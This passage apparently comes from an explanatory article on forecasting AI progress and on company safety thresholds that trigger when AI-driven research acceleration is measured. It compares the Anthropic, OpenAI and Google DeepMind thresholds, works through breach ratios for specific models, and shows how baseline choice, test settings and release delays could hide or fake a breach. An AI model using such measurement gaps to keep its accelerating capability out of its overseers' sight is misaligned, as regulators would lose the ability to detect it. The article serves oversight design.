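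The paper's forecast for October 2028 can't be graded yet. It puts the frontier at about 4.4 units, which the paper converts into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion is exponential, so a small difference in units makes a large difference in the horizon. The paper's text gives the expected three-year gain as 1.65 units, but its chart caption gives 1.8, and that 0.15-unit difference changes the predicted horizon by about 74%.

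Other apparent misses come from changes in how models are tested. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 on its Intelligence Index in September, 6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, PYMNTS reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had replaced half of the index in October, so the 12-point difference over about ten weeks may not reflect capability gains alone. Scores also depend on the effort setting. One step below maximum effort, Fable 5.2 ties with its rivals at 62, according to thezvi.

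Someone who had forecast 57 for November would miss by 8 points and might conclude that progress had sped up. Running GPT-6 Astra on the new version would show how much of the miss came from the change of test. Costa therefore wants forecasters to specify the benchmark version, harness, budget and grading rule before the results come in. He also warns that a narrow confidence band around a fitted line doesn't cover changes in the test.

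### Safety rules that depend on a trend

Errors like these matter beyond forecasting because AI companies have written the rate of progress into their safety policies. The companies worry that AI systems could take over AI research and make progress too fast for safeguards to keep up.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the thresholds in three companies' policies. Anthropic's is double the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number given.

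The doubling and the fivefold increase both add one extra year of progress. A year at double speed delivers two years' worth, and three months at five times the normal speed delivers fifteen months' worth. Anterola and colleagues propose the fivefold version as a common minimum for all three companies. They would measure each company's progress on the ECI, divide its recent rate by a baseline rate, and count a ratio of 5 or more over at least three months as a breach.

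The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024 alone or 2018 to 2024. If it moved forward with the data, steady acceleration would raise the baseline along with the current rate, and the ratio might never reach 5.

#### Did Claude Mythos cross the line?

Anterola and colleagues applied their rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI in April 2026. That version uses different benchmarks, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on it 134 days earlier, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the 16.4 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.7, well short of 5.

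A rate of 2.7 times normal is above Anthropic's threshold of 2, but whether it would count depends on how one reads the policy. Over 134 days, that rate produces about 0.6 years of extra progress, so Mythos falls short if the policy requires a full extra year. Mythos might qualify if a doubled rate is enough, but it would still have to meet Anthropic's second condition, that automation caused the speed-up.

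The baseline is debatable too, because it ends with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model. On Epoch's public scale, Anthropic's models gained 15.5 points a year over the baseline period. Ending the period four months earlier, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lowers the rate to 12.0 points a year. If the rate fell by the same proportion on Anthropic's scale, the ratio for Mythos would rise from 2.7 to 3.4.

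#### One model, eight answers

GPT-6.2 Astra is a more extreme example. It scored about 174 on 17 November, and GPT-6 Astra is too recent to be the comparison under the three-month rule. Anterola and colleagues compare a model with earlier ones that had set a record for the company. That makes GPT-5.5 Pro, from April, the comparison, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower in July. But GPT-5.5 Pro is a setting of GPT-5.5, and an auditor might reasonably exclude it. GPT-5.6 Sol would then be the comparison, and OpenAI's rate would rise from 21.6 points a year to 36.1.

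| Baseline | Points a year | Ratio, compared with GPT-5.5 Pro | Ratio, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Frontier before April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Reasoning models since September 2024 | 14 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI's own gain during 2024 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Across the eight cases, the same release is between 1.3 and 6.0 times as fast as the baseline. It breaches the fivefold rule in one case and is more than twice as fast in six. OpenAI's policy uses 2024 as its baseline, so the bottom row is the most relevant to OpenAI, and both ratios there are well below 5. The 6.0 ratio also mixes two editions of the index, and it would drop below 5 if the newer edition gave GPT-5.6 Sol a little over 2 points more.

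#### How testing could trigger or hide a breach

A change of setting can have the same effect as a change of baseline. Pro mode added 3.0 ECI points to GPT-5.5. Suppose a company's next model is on trend, gaining 3.5 points in 90 days, but the tester runs only the new model in a similar mode. The measured gain becomes 6.5 points, or 1.9 times the normal rate. Now suppose progress has doubled, to a gain of 6.9 points, but the tester uses the stronger mode only for the old model. The measured gain is then 3.9 points, close to the usual 3.5.

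Anterola and colleagues recognise that the harness and the computing budget affect scores. They would recalculate the baseline if better harnesses also help older models. This would require rerunning the old models, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn them.

A company can also lower its measured rate by delaying a release, because the rule divides the gain by the time between releases. If Anthropic had held Mythos back for two more months, the ratio would have fallen from 2.7 to 1.8 without any change in the model. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company. They suggest that this may require external audits, because outsiders often don't know that date.

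The two kinds of threshold also differ in how soon anyone could detect a breach. At five times the current pace, the frontier would gain about 17 points in 90 days, far more than any plausible measurement error. At double the pace, it would gain 7 points instead of 3.5, a difference that the error on a single step could hide. A regulator who relied on ECI scores might need most of a year to confirm a doubling, and by then the company could already be using the faster models to build their successors.
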